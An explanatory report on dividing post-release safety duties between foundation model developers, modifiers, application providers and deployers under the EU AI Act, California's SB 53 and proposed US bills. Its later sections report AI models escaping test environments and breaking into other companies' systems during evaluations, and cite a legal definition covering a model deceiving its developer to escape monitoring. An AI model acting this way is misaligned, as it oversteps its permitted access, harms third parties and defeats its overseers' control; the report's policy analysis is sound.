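# Dividing safety duties between foundation model developers and downstream deployers

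## The companies in the chain and the three duties

A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on very broad data and that other organisations can adapt to many tasks. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. Some people use such a model directly, through a chatbot that its developer runs. Others use it through another company's product, such as a bank's help line or a hospital's record system, and may not know which model is underneath. Dividing the safety duties means deciding which of these companies should watch for harm after release, which should report it, and which should repair it.

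How to divide safety duties was a less pressing question for earlier AI systems. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the developer and the user of a single-purpose system often built it together, so both knew or could foresee what might go wrong. More parties handle a general-purpose model, and the company that trained it cannot foresee every use that others will find for it.

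### From the trained model to the public

The model developer is the organisation that trains the model. Training sets the model's weights, the very large collection of numbers that determines how it responds to any input. Few organisations can afford this. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer (2024), in *Global AI Governance*, put the price of building a GPT-4-level model at roughly $100 million, which they considered a conservative estimate. The developer also decides when to release the model and trains it to refuse certain requests.

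A modifier changes a model that someone else trained, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, often from one field. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) includes among its examples Meditron, a version of Llama fine-tuned for medicine. Modifiers exist because model developers lack the staff and specialist knowledge to adapt their models to every trade. There are many of them because fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, according to research cited in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). The paper also reports that Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to 18,000 during 2023. It describes a finding that fine-tuning on harmless,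 commonly used data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training.

An application provider builds a product on a model and offers it under its own name. It writes the system instructions, which the model receives with every user's question, and designs the user interface. It may also connect the model to a database or other software. A company that wants such a product can build one with its own staff, hire a specialist firm, or buy from a software vendor such as Salesforce or SAP, which have added general models to their existing products.

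The deployer is the organisation that uses the product under its own authority, such as a hospital, bank or school. It decides which staff may use the product and for what, and whether a person checks the output before anyone acts on it. The output also affects people beyond the deployer, such as patients or loan applicants, who may never use the system themselves.

The literature does not use these terms consistently, which can mislead a reader who moves between papers. Hacker and colleagues call a company that adapts a model a deployer, while Williams and colleagues call it a downstream developer. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, calls both the model developer and the application provider "providers", the first of a general-purpose AI model and the second of an AI system. The papers also disagree about what counts as modifying a model.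 Williams and colleagues include new prompts and surrounding software, while Hacker and colleagues say that a firm which only writes prompts, or supplies the model with documents to consult, has arguably not modified it. The narrower usage is more useful for dividing duties, because a firm that has never altered the weights has no change to them to undo.

One firm can hold several of these roles. OpenAI trains models, sells access to them and runs its own chatbot (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, 2026). Cen and colleagues call an organisation upstream of another if it supplies something that the other's AI work depends on, and they call the recipient downstream. Modifiers, application providers and deployers are all downstream of the model developer, but the supply chain as a whole is closer to a web than a line. Cen and colleagues extracted relationships among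 about 9,700 organisations, including chip makers, data suppliers and investors, from more than 13,000 public documents. Their search started from 36 large model developers and could not cover private deals, so the real web is presumably bigger. It also contains firms that fit none of the four roles neatly. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes intermediaries that sell fine-tuning or monitoring as a service, and a company may well have hired one of them to do a task that a law assigns to the company itself.

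Knowledge, like the work, is spread along the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users know best what they will use a system for but may not know about weaknesses that someone further up the chain has already found.

### Monitoring, incident reporting and remediation

Monitoring means collecting and examining information after release to detect harm or the risk of it. Companies also test before release, but mostly in controlled settings, and a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, gives both as reasons to keep measuring a system once it is in use. A third reason is that the product changes after release. Model developers alter weights, safety filters and system instructions, and downstream parties alter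 their own instructions and the documents that the model consults. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 122 studies, notes that the system a regulator inspects may therefore not be the one running a week later.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds. For a medical product, functionality monitoring would check that the answers are still right, perhaps by running a fixed set of test questions after every update. Operational monitoring would check that the service stays available on the ward. Human factors monitoring would look at what clinicians do with the answers, including how often they overrule them. The other three kinds cover security against attack and misuse, compliance with the law, and effects on society. A company could do one of these well and neglect the rest. For example, it could confirm from its server logs that the product answered every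 question within a second, but never check whether the answers were safe to follow.

Incident reporting means telling an authority, or another company in the chain, that harm or a dangerous event has occurred. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), recipients can use these reports to prevent a repetition, spot a new kind of risk, judge whether a safeguard works, or price an insurance policy. A report usually gives a timeline, a description of the system and some account of the cause. The reporting company may not know the cause yet. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes how the European Commission at first asks only for the likely cause and leaves the definitive one to a final report. Forms differ in length and content between schemes. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* proposes 29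 criteria that countries could share.

An authority that receives safety reports can compare cases across many firms and compel action, while a supplier that receives them may be able to fix the product. A relay duty requires a company to pass safety information to another company in the chain, which must then act on it. Voluntary guidance already recommends the first of these steps. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises downstream firms to report critical vulnerabilities and incidents to the company that supplied the model.

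Remediation means stopping a harm and preventing its return. A company can correct the fault, restrict use, issue a warning, withdraw the product, or compensate the person harmed. Chaturvedi and colleagues stress that nobody can locate and patch a language model's error as a programmer patches a bug, because the error arises from the weights as a whole. So companies often work around the fault, for example by adding a filter that blocks a type of answer, rewriting the system instructions, going back to an earlier version of the model, or switching off one feature while they retrain the model.

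The three duties require different resources. To monitor, a company needs records and preferably some knowledge of what happened to people afterwards. To report an incident, it needs to have recognised it and to know where to send the report. To remediate, it needs control over the part that failed, or at least over the decision to stop using it. People in the field have not agreed on who should do which. At workshops that NIST's AI centre held in 2025, participants asked who is responsible for remediating incidents, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

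### Hosted and open-weight models

The division of safety duties depends largely on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and customers send it questions over a network without ever holding the weights. A version that a customer has paid to fine-tune is often hosted this way too. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes this arrangement for customised models, in which the model developer supplies the base model and computing power, the downstream firm supplies data and expertise from its own field, and users reach the result as an online service.

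Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. The developer may attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but the licence is hard to enforce once copies circulate. Many of these models run on fairly cheap local hardware, as Srikumar and colleagues note, where the developer cannot directly see how people use them. A participant in the NIST workshops described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract."

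The two categories overlap, because a cloud company can also host an open-weight model. Its customers then depend on it much as they would on the developer of a closed model. The developer of a hosted model may not see how customers use it. AWS's *Data retention* states that Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business offers other companies' models, does not share customers' questions or the model's answers with the model's developer. Bedrock stores neither for some models. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its two successors, it normally keeps both for up to 30 days, and Amazon's own staff may review them, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access.

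The table gives the usual position for a product that an organisation such as a hospital uses. Contracts can shift some of the entries.

| What someone must control | Model developer hosts | Cloud company hosts | Downstream party runs an open-weight copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model developer | Cloud company, on terms agreed with the model developer | Whoever runs the copy |
| System instructions | Application provider; the model developer may add its own | Application provider; the model developer or host may add its own | Application provider, or whoever runs the copy |
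| Usage records | Model developer and application provider, as far as each keeps them | Cloud company and application provider, as far as each keeps them | Whoever runs the copy, if it keeps any |
| User interface | Application provider | Application provider | Application provider |
| Contact with the people affected | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

The bottom two rows stay the same in every column. Moving from a hosted model to an open-weight copy changes who holds the weights and the records, but the patient still deals with the hospital. A consumer product may have no separate deployer, in which case the application provider deals with users directly.

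### A wrong dose

In this invented case, a software firm fine-tunes a general model on dosing guidelines and on worked examples from hospital pharmacists. It writes the system instructions, links the model to a drug reference, and sells the result under its own name as a medicine-dosing assistant. The firm is both modifier and application provider. A hospital group, the deployer, buys the assistant for its wards. Doctors enter a patient's age, weight, kidney function and intended drug, and the assistant displays a suggested dose. For one patient, it displays the full dose of a blood thinner, although she needs a much smaller one because her kidneys are failing. The doctor accepts the figure, a nurse gives the drug, and two days later the patient has a serious bleed.

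Several faults could have produced that figure, and they would look the same to someone at the bedside. The original model may have linked the drug to the wrong dose. The firm's examples may have included too few patients with kidney disease, or its drug reference may have been out of date. If the model developer hosts the model, it may have updated the weights the week before. Whatever the source of the error, it may have gone uncaught because the hospital group dropped a pharmacist's check when it brought the assistant in.

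Patients on blood thinners sometimes bleed at the correct dose, so the ward may see nothing unusual. A pharmacist who traces the bleed to the assistant has only one case, and cannot tell from it whether the fault is a rare slip or a pattern. The software firm has other hospitals as customers and may have a record of the question and the suggested dose, but it may never learn that the patient bled. The model developer may have no record at all, and if it does, it may have no reason to notice one dosing query.

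It is unclear who would report the problem, and to whom. The hospital group might inform a health authority, the software firm, both or neither. If informed, the firm would have to decide whether to tell the model developer, perhaps before it knew whether its own fine-tuning was to blame. Each company could stay silent because it sincerely believed another was at fault. It is also unclear who would tell the patient that software had played a part.

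To repair the error, the hospital group could stop using the assistant that night, but this would not help other hospitals. The software firm could rewrite the instructions or retrain its version, if it knew what to correct. The model developer could change the underlying model, but this might disrupt products that had worked well until then. If the firm had installed an open-weight copy on the hospital group's own servers, the developer could publish a corrected model, but someone else would have to install it and repeat the fine-tuning. Other firms will have built on the same original weights, so their products may also contain the error if it began there.

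## How current law divides the duties

Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer will have to report an incident like the bleed in the dosing example to the application provider, which will then have to report it to a national authority. These duties take effect in December 2027 for some products and in August 2028 for others, so the Act would not have required the hospital group or the software firm to report a bleed in December 2026. The Act's rules for model developers already apply. In the United States, the main state laws impose reporting duties on developers of the very largest models, but not on anyone downstream.

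### Dates under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their use. Its heaviest duties concern two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group covers systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or scoring people for credit. The second covers systems that are products regulated by the existing product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. Many medical devices meet that test. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and its strictest duties apply to those that carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

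The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a few days before they were due to start. It also postponed the rules for Annex I products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The reasons given in its preamble are that the technical standards and the national authorities were late. By October 2026 only one of the standards had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month.

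The postponement covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk and those that bind deployers. It does not cover the articles on the application provider's monitoring and reporting, which are in a later chapter that has formally applied since August 2026. However, those articles concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that give a system that status do not apply yet. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore tells firms that incident reporting begins on the two later dates.

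The amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start, until their design changes significantly. The preamble extends this exemption to new units of the same type and model. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline to comply, 2 August 2030. A firm therefore has some reason to sell its first unit before the rules start and to describe later changes as minor.

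### From the deployer to the authority

Once the rules apply, reporting starts with the deployer. Article 26 requires it to monitor the system according to the application provider's instructions and to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the application provider, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for product safety. If it cannot reach the application provider, it takes over the provider's duty to report. It must also stop using the system if it has reason to think the system endangers people even when staff follow the instructions.

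The EU definition of a serious incident, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* sets beside several others, covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

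A near miss, such as a pharmacist catching a dose that would have killed a patient, is not a serious incident. The hospital might still have to warn the application provider and the authority, under its separate duty to report a system that presents a risk.

Article 72 gives the application provider the main monitoring duty. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use, drawing on deployers and other sources. The Act does not specify what a hospital must hand over, and a firm that never learns what happened to patients can formally comply while missing most of the harm. The Commission was going to prescribe a template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must issue by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules start.

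Under Article 73, the application provider must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. It must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action, but it must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Article 20 also requires it to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the Act's rules. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

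The Omnibus also changed who receives some of these reports. If the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system built on it, the application provider reports to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, which passes the information to the national authority. The amended article, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, makes exceptions for Annex I products, critical infrastructure, courts, and certain police, border and financial uses. A firm that builds on an unrelated company's model still reports to the national authority. Which regulator receives the report first can therefore depend on who developed the model, which the user may not know.

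Companies still lack final guidance on reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* opened a consultation that closed in November 2025, and the Commission later planned to finish the guidance during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. It has apparently not done so, since Latvijas Banka's notice, which already gives the postponed dates, still lists the guidance as a draft. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the draft narrows reportable breaches of fundamental rights to those that interfere with the rights significantly and on a large scale, as a discriminatory recruitment system might.

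### What the model developer must report

The developer of a model with systemic risk has its own reporting duty, whether or not anyone has built a high-risk product on the model. Article 55 requires it to track and document serious incidents and to report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later.

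The article sets no number of days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets time limits for developers that choose to sign it. These limits follow those of Article 73, with an extra category for cybersecurity.

| Type of incident | Application provider of a high-risk system (Article 73) | Model developer that has signed the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
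| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code's time limit for reporting an incident starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that never learns this cannot miss the deadline. The Code tries to reduce this problem by asking signatories to search news reports, research papers and incident databases. It also asks them to tell downstream parties about any channel for reporting incidents directly to the developer, though it cannot require those parties to use one.

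*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises the Code's other demands. Signatories must gather user feedback after release, talk to the people their models affect, and give application providers up-to-date documentation within 14 days of a request. If a systemic risk proves unacceptable, they must restrict or withdraw the model until they have reduced the risk. These measures all concern large dangers, such as help with weapons or attacks on computer networks. A model that sometimes gives the wrong dose of one drug would not normally trigger them.

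Developers of models without systemic risk do not have to report incidents. They must still document the model for the companies that build on it, unless they release it under a free and open-source licence. Many products could therefore be built on a small open-weight model whose developer has no duty to monitor any of them.

### Changes of role and the duties of suppliers

A company's duties can change depending on what it does with someone else's system. According to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, Article 25 makes a firm the provider of a high-risk system if it sells the system under its own name, substantially modifies it, or puts it to a high-risk use. A bank that buys a general office assistant and uses it to score loan applicants would take on the full duties of an application provider, including those in Articles 72 and 73.

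The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it still has to help. The Omnibus specified that this help consists of technical documentation, warnings about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Under the same paragraph, a provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which may take only a sentence in its terms of service.

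A different paragraph covers suppliers of components, including the model. The application provider of a high-risk system and its supplier must agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give so that the application provider can meet its obligations. The Omnibus made breaches of both paragraphs punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The developer of an open-weight model therefore seems to need a written agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk product on it. The Act does not specify how this should work when a firm has downloaded the weights and the developer does not know the firm exists.

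Under these provisions, information mostly flows down the chain. Article 25 does not require the application provider to tell the model developer about incidents, but a contract may, and a careful developer would presumably ask for such a term.

A modifier can also become the provider of a new general-purpose model, under a separate test from the one for high-risk systems. The Act sets no threshold, but the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a rule of thumb based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Under this rule, a modifier becomes a model provider if its modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵. If the modifier cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with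 systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for any other.

Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to the threshold. A typical job costs less than 1% of the original training, so if compute is roughly proportional to cost, it falls short by a factor of more than 30. The rule spares small firms from documenting a model they barely changed. But compute is a poor measure of danger, because a modifier can weaken a model's safety training with very little compute. When that happens, the modifier has no duties as a model provider, and the original developer may not know that the modified version exists. If the modifier's product is also not high-risk, nobody has to monitor that version for harm.

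### The United States

No US federal law deals specifically with AI incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found that companies must report some of them under laws written for other purposes. A listed company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once it decides that the incident is material to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. If a developer finds alarming behaviour in testing and no such law applies, it may have no clear duty to disclose it, though bills in Congress would change this.

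California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the most important state law. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of four events:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
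- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The last of these covers behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, which the EU's definition does not. The rest of the list is much narrower than the EU's. "Catastrophic risk" refers to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through means such as a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority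 within 24 hours. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Members of the public can also report incidents, but SB 53 does not require a hospital or a software firm to do so.

New York's RAISE Act will add a second regime on 1 January 2027. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that the amended text adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version tied reporting to critical harm, meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. The amended text gives developers only 72 hours to report, so a company subject to both laws will probably work to New York's deadline.

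Colorado came closest to spreading duties along the supply chain. Its 2024 act concerned discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. A deployer that discovered discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general. The developer would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of. A credible report from a single deployer was enough to start the developer's 90 days, so one deployer's discovery would have reached the others. These reporting duties never took effect, because the legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026 and then, in May, replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that starts in January 2027.

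### Twenty other jurisdictions

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined what governments outside the United States and China had done about such models. The jurisdictions they studied, which include the EU, have no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. They read the original texts provision by provision, looking for four things: systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions with some means of detecting breaches, and serious incident reporting. They recorded confirmed absences as carefully as rules.

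Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven have provisions in all four, but just five have more than one provision in every area. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and three quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI. The survey includes strategies, guidance and proposals as well as statutes, so a government that publishes a lot of guidance will look less committed in these percentages than one that publishes none.

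Where the duties are binding, they usually fall on deployers, purchasers, online platforms and firms that a regulator already supervises, rather than on the company that built the model. Schwab and colleagues trace this to the institutions involved. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates that predate general-purpose AI, and governments added AI incidents to reporting channels designed for something else. A bank regulator, for instance, can demand reports from banks but has no authority over a model developer abroad. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

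Most of the surveyed governments regulate users of AI because those are the parties they can reach. This is nearly the reverse of California's approach, which regulates developers because many of them are based there. Neither approach requires that a deployer's discovery reach the developer that might be able to act on it.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 tested the rules for model developers. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. No customer, finished product or deployer was involved, so a law that relied on deployers to notice and report harm would have left that to the victim.

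OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and notified the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The first conclusion fits Article 55, which places its duty on the model developer even when no deployer has bought or used the model. The break-in also affected another company's systems, an actual consequence that could count as serious harm to property. The Code has its own five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

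A similar event could fall outside the Act for several reasons. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that an incident with a wholly unreleased model is exempt. The Commission's view that a model's life begins with its main training run counts against this argument. If somebody stopped an escaped model before it did damage, none of the four outcomes in the definition would have occurred. The Act also leaves unclear how severe any damage must be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

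California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Under SB 53, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and this break-in at a software company injured nobody. The incident was therefore reportable in the EU but not in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. GovAI also criticises the EU's rules because they do not require an independent investigation after a report.

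Such events are no longer rare. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a test in which a Google model entered the systems of three real companies, and Anthropic has reported similar incidents. Schwab and colleagues mention 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded across ten evaluation runs. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that, for now, companies decide how, when and what to report.

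### The wrong dose under EU rules

In the EU, software that proposes a dose for a particular patient would very probably count as a medical device that an outside body must assess. The dosing assistant would then be high-risk under Annex I, and the AI Act's duties would apply to it from August 2028. Until then, the software firm is bound by medical device law, which already requires manufacturers to report serious incidents within 15 days in most cases, and within 10 if the patient dies or their health seriously and unexpectedly deteriorates.

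From August 2028, the hospital group would have to tell the software firm about the bleed and then tell the authority. The firm's report would still go through the device system, because Article 73 limits AI Act reports on medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. The firm would not have to report the same injury twice, but its report could enter a database of device failures without reaching the officials who supervise the underlying model.

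The time limits run from awareness, so they don't start until somebody connects the bleed with the assistant. Ten hospitals might each see one unexplained bleed and report nothing. According to a comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite, neither the EU's rules nor SB 53 has a mechanism for adding up related incidents that are individually too small to report.

If the hospital group does make the connection, it has a clear way to tell the software firm, but nothing guarantees that the report will go further. The firm need not tell the model developer unless their contract requires it. If the developer did find out, it would have to report to the AI Office only if its model carried systemic risk and had probably contributed to the bleed. It would have no express duty to warn other firms that had built medical products on the same weights, though an update to its documentation might alert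 them. The supplier agreement under Article 25 could fill some of these gaps. But by August 2027 the Commission must decide where to relax certain articles, including Article 25, for products covered by other safety laws that protect people equally well, and medical devices are among the candidates.

The duties to repair also do not extend beyond the software firm to the model developer. The hospital group must suspend use if it thinks the assistant is dangerous, and the firm must correct or withdraw it. If the error began in the original weights, the firm can add a filter or switch to another model, but the AI Act gives it no right to a corrected model. If the firm sold the assistant before August 2028 and has not significantly changed the design, the Act's duties on the firm and the hospital group do not yet apply, and device law remains the only protection.

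Deployers of Annex III systems must tell people when a system helps make decisions about them. The Act has no such rule for systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so it would not require the hospital group to tell the patient about the assistant.

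## Two views that put the main burden on one party

Under current law, a report about the wrong dose could reach the software firm but never the model developer. One way to close such gaps is to make a single party responsible for most of what goes wrong. Supporters of a developer-first approach would choose the company that trained the model. They include the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and the sponsors of several bills in the US Congress. Supporters of a deployer-first approach would leave the main duties with the firms that build products on a model and the organisations that use those products. The White House took roughly this position in March 2026, and some model developers tell their customers to do their own safety testing.

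Most proposals on both sides concern liability, which determines who pays after harm occurs. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for it early and stop it, even though liability does not require the company to monitor or repair anything. The company has less reason to report the harm, since a report may help somebody sue.

### The least-cost avoider

Both approaches rest, openly or not, on the principle from the economics of law that the duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), where he called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". Many writers now say "least-cost avoider". Calabresi wanted to minimise the total cost of accidents, which includes both the harm and the money spent preventing it. By that standard, no one should take a precaution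 that costs more than the harm it prevents.

In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the test to select the party best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. A company that could repair a fault for almost nothing fails this test if it has no way to learn of the fault.

The principle can put the burden on either party, depending on how many products are affected. Suppose, using invented figures, that the wrong dose comes from the original model. The developer could retrain the model to remove the error for €2 million, or each firm with a product built on the model could add a filter for €50,000. If ten products can give the wrong dose, the filters cost €500,000 in total, and the firms are the cheaper avoiders. If a hundred products can, the filters cost €5 million, and the developer is the cheaper avoider. The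 costs are equal at 40 products.

But the developer must first find the error. If that means another €4 million of testing in medical settings that it knows little about, its total cost rises to €6 million, and the break-even point moves to 120 products. If a software firm has already found the error and passes it on, the developer saves most of the €4 million. So who the least-cost avoider is depends partly on whether companies share what they know, which the law can influence.

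If companies could bargain easily, they might use contracts to move the duty to whichever party could fulfill it at the lowest cost, wherever the law first put it, but the patient takes no part in that bargain.

### The case for the model developer

If the wrong dose comes from the original weights, every product built on them may give the same dose. A software firm can protect only its own customers, while the developer of a hosted model can correct the error once for everybody. If the weights are secret, no other company can retrain the model without the developer's help.

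Customers also cannot inspect a model as fully as its developer can. A hospital can try the dosing assistant on sample patients, but it cannot see which data the model learned from or which tests it failed before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, starts from this difference. Its findings state that frontier developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the information and controls on which a model's safety depends, and are therefore "best positioned to prevent harm." This is the least-cost avoider argument, though the bill does not use the term. The findings add that developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to downstream companies, which have limited ability to test the model or guard against its faults. The bill cites no evidence for either finding, though the one about access is hard to dispute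 for a closed model.

There are also few large developers to supervise, whereas thousands of organisations build on their models. A regulator with a few dozen specialists could visit every frontier developer several times a year but could not visit all their customers that often.

The Institute's bill would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. The developer could escape that role only by proving that someone else changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this change caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning, prompts and reference documents would not count as such a change. In the dosing example, the developer might therefore remain the manufacturer even if the error came from the software firm's training examples, which included too few patients with kidney disease. The firm could also be liable. If the model was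 defective, the patient could recover the full sum from any company whose conduct helped cause the harm, and that company could then claim a share from the others.

Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a court deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether the companies had monitored it after release, offered a channel for reports of harm and near misses, and investigated and corrected what they found. The developer would also have to keep logs, test results and incident reports for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against it if they were missing. The bill would create strong incentives to monitor and repair models, but it does not require any company to report incidents to an authority.

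Some supporters would not require the victim to prove a defect. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI creates risks to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, and that American law already has a framework for such activities, the doctrine of ultrahazardous activity. Under this doctrine, whoever carries on the activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Courts have long applied it to blasting with explosives.

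The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a second model bill, applies this doctrine to the development, training and release of frontier models. It covers only catastrophic harm, which means any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

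Only frontier developers would be liable under this bill. It exempts application providers, deployers, cloud companies and users if they are independent of the developer, and it voids any contract that makes them cover the developer's losses. Other laws would still apply to them. The bill adds up the deaths and injuries that one developer's models cause over twelve months, so a hundred fatal dosing errors at a hundred hospitals could qualify if someone connected the deaths with the model. California's SB 53 counts only single incidents.

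The bill is especially strict about open-weight models. For five years after release, the developer would be responsible for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe caused by its model or a model derived from it. Once the weights were released, the developer could do little to prevent a catastrophe because it could not recall the copies, so the rule would mainly influence the decision to release them.

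### The SAFE AI Act and other bills

The most ambitious developer-first proposal in Congress is the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) published an outline in November 2026 and a discussion draft soon afterwards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Maloy's argument that companies building the most powerful systems "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use. Jacobs said the companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. The outline includes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

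Under the draft, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it in *The strongest AI bills yet*, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most measures would not start for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately.

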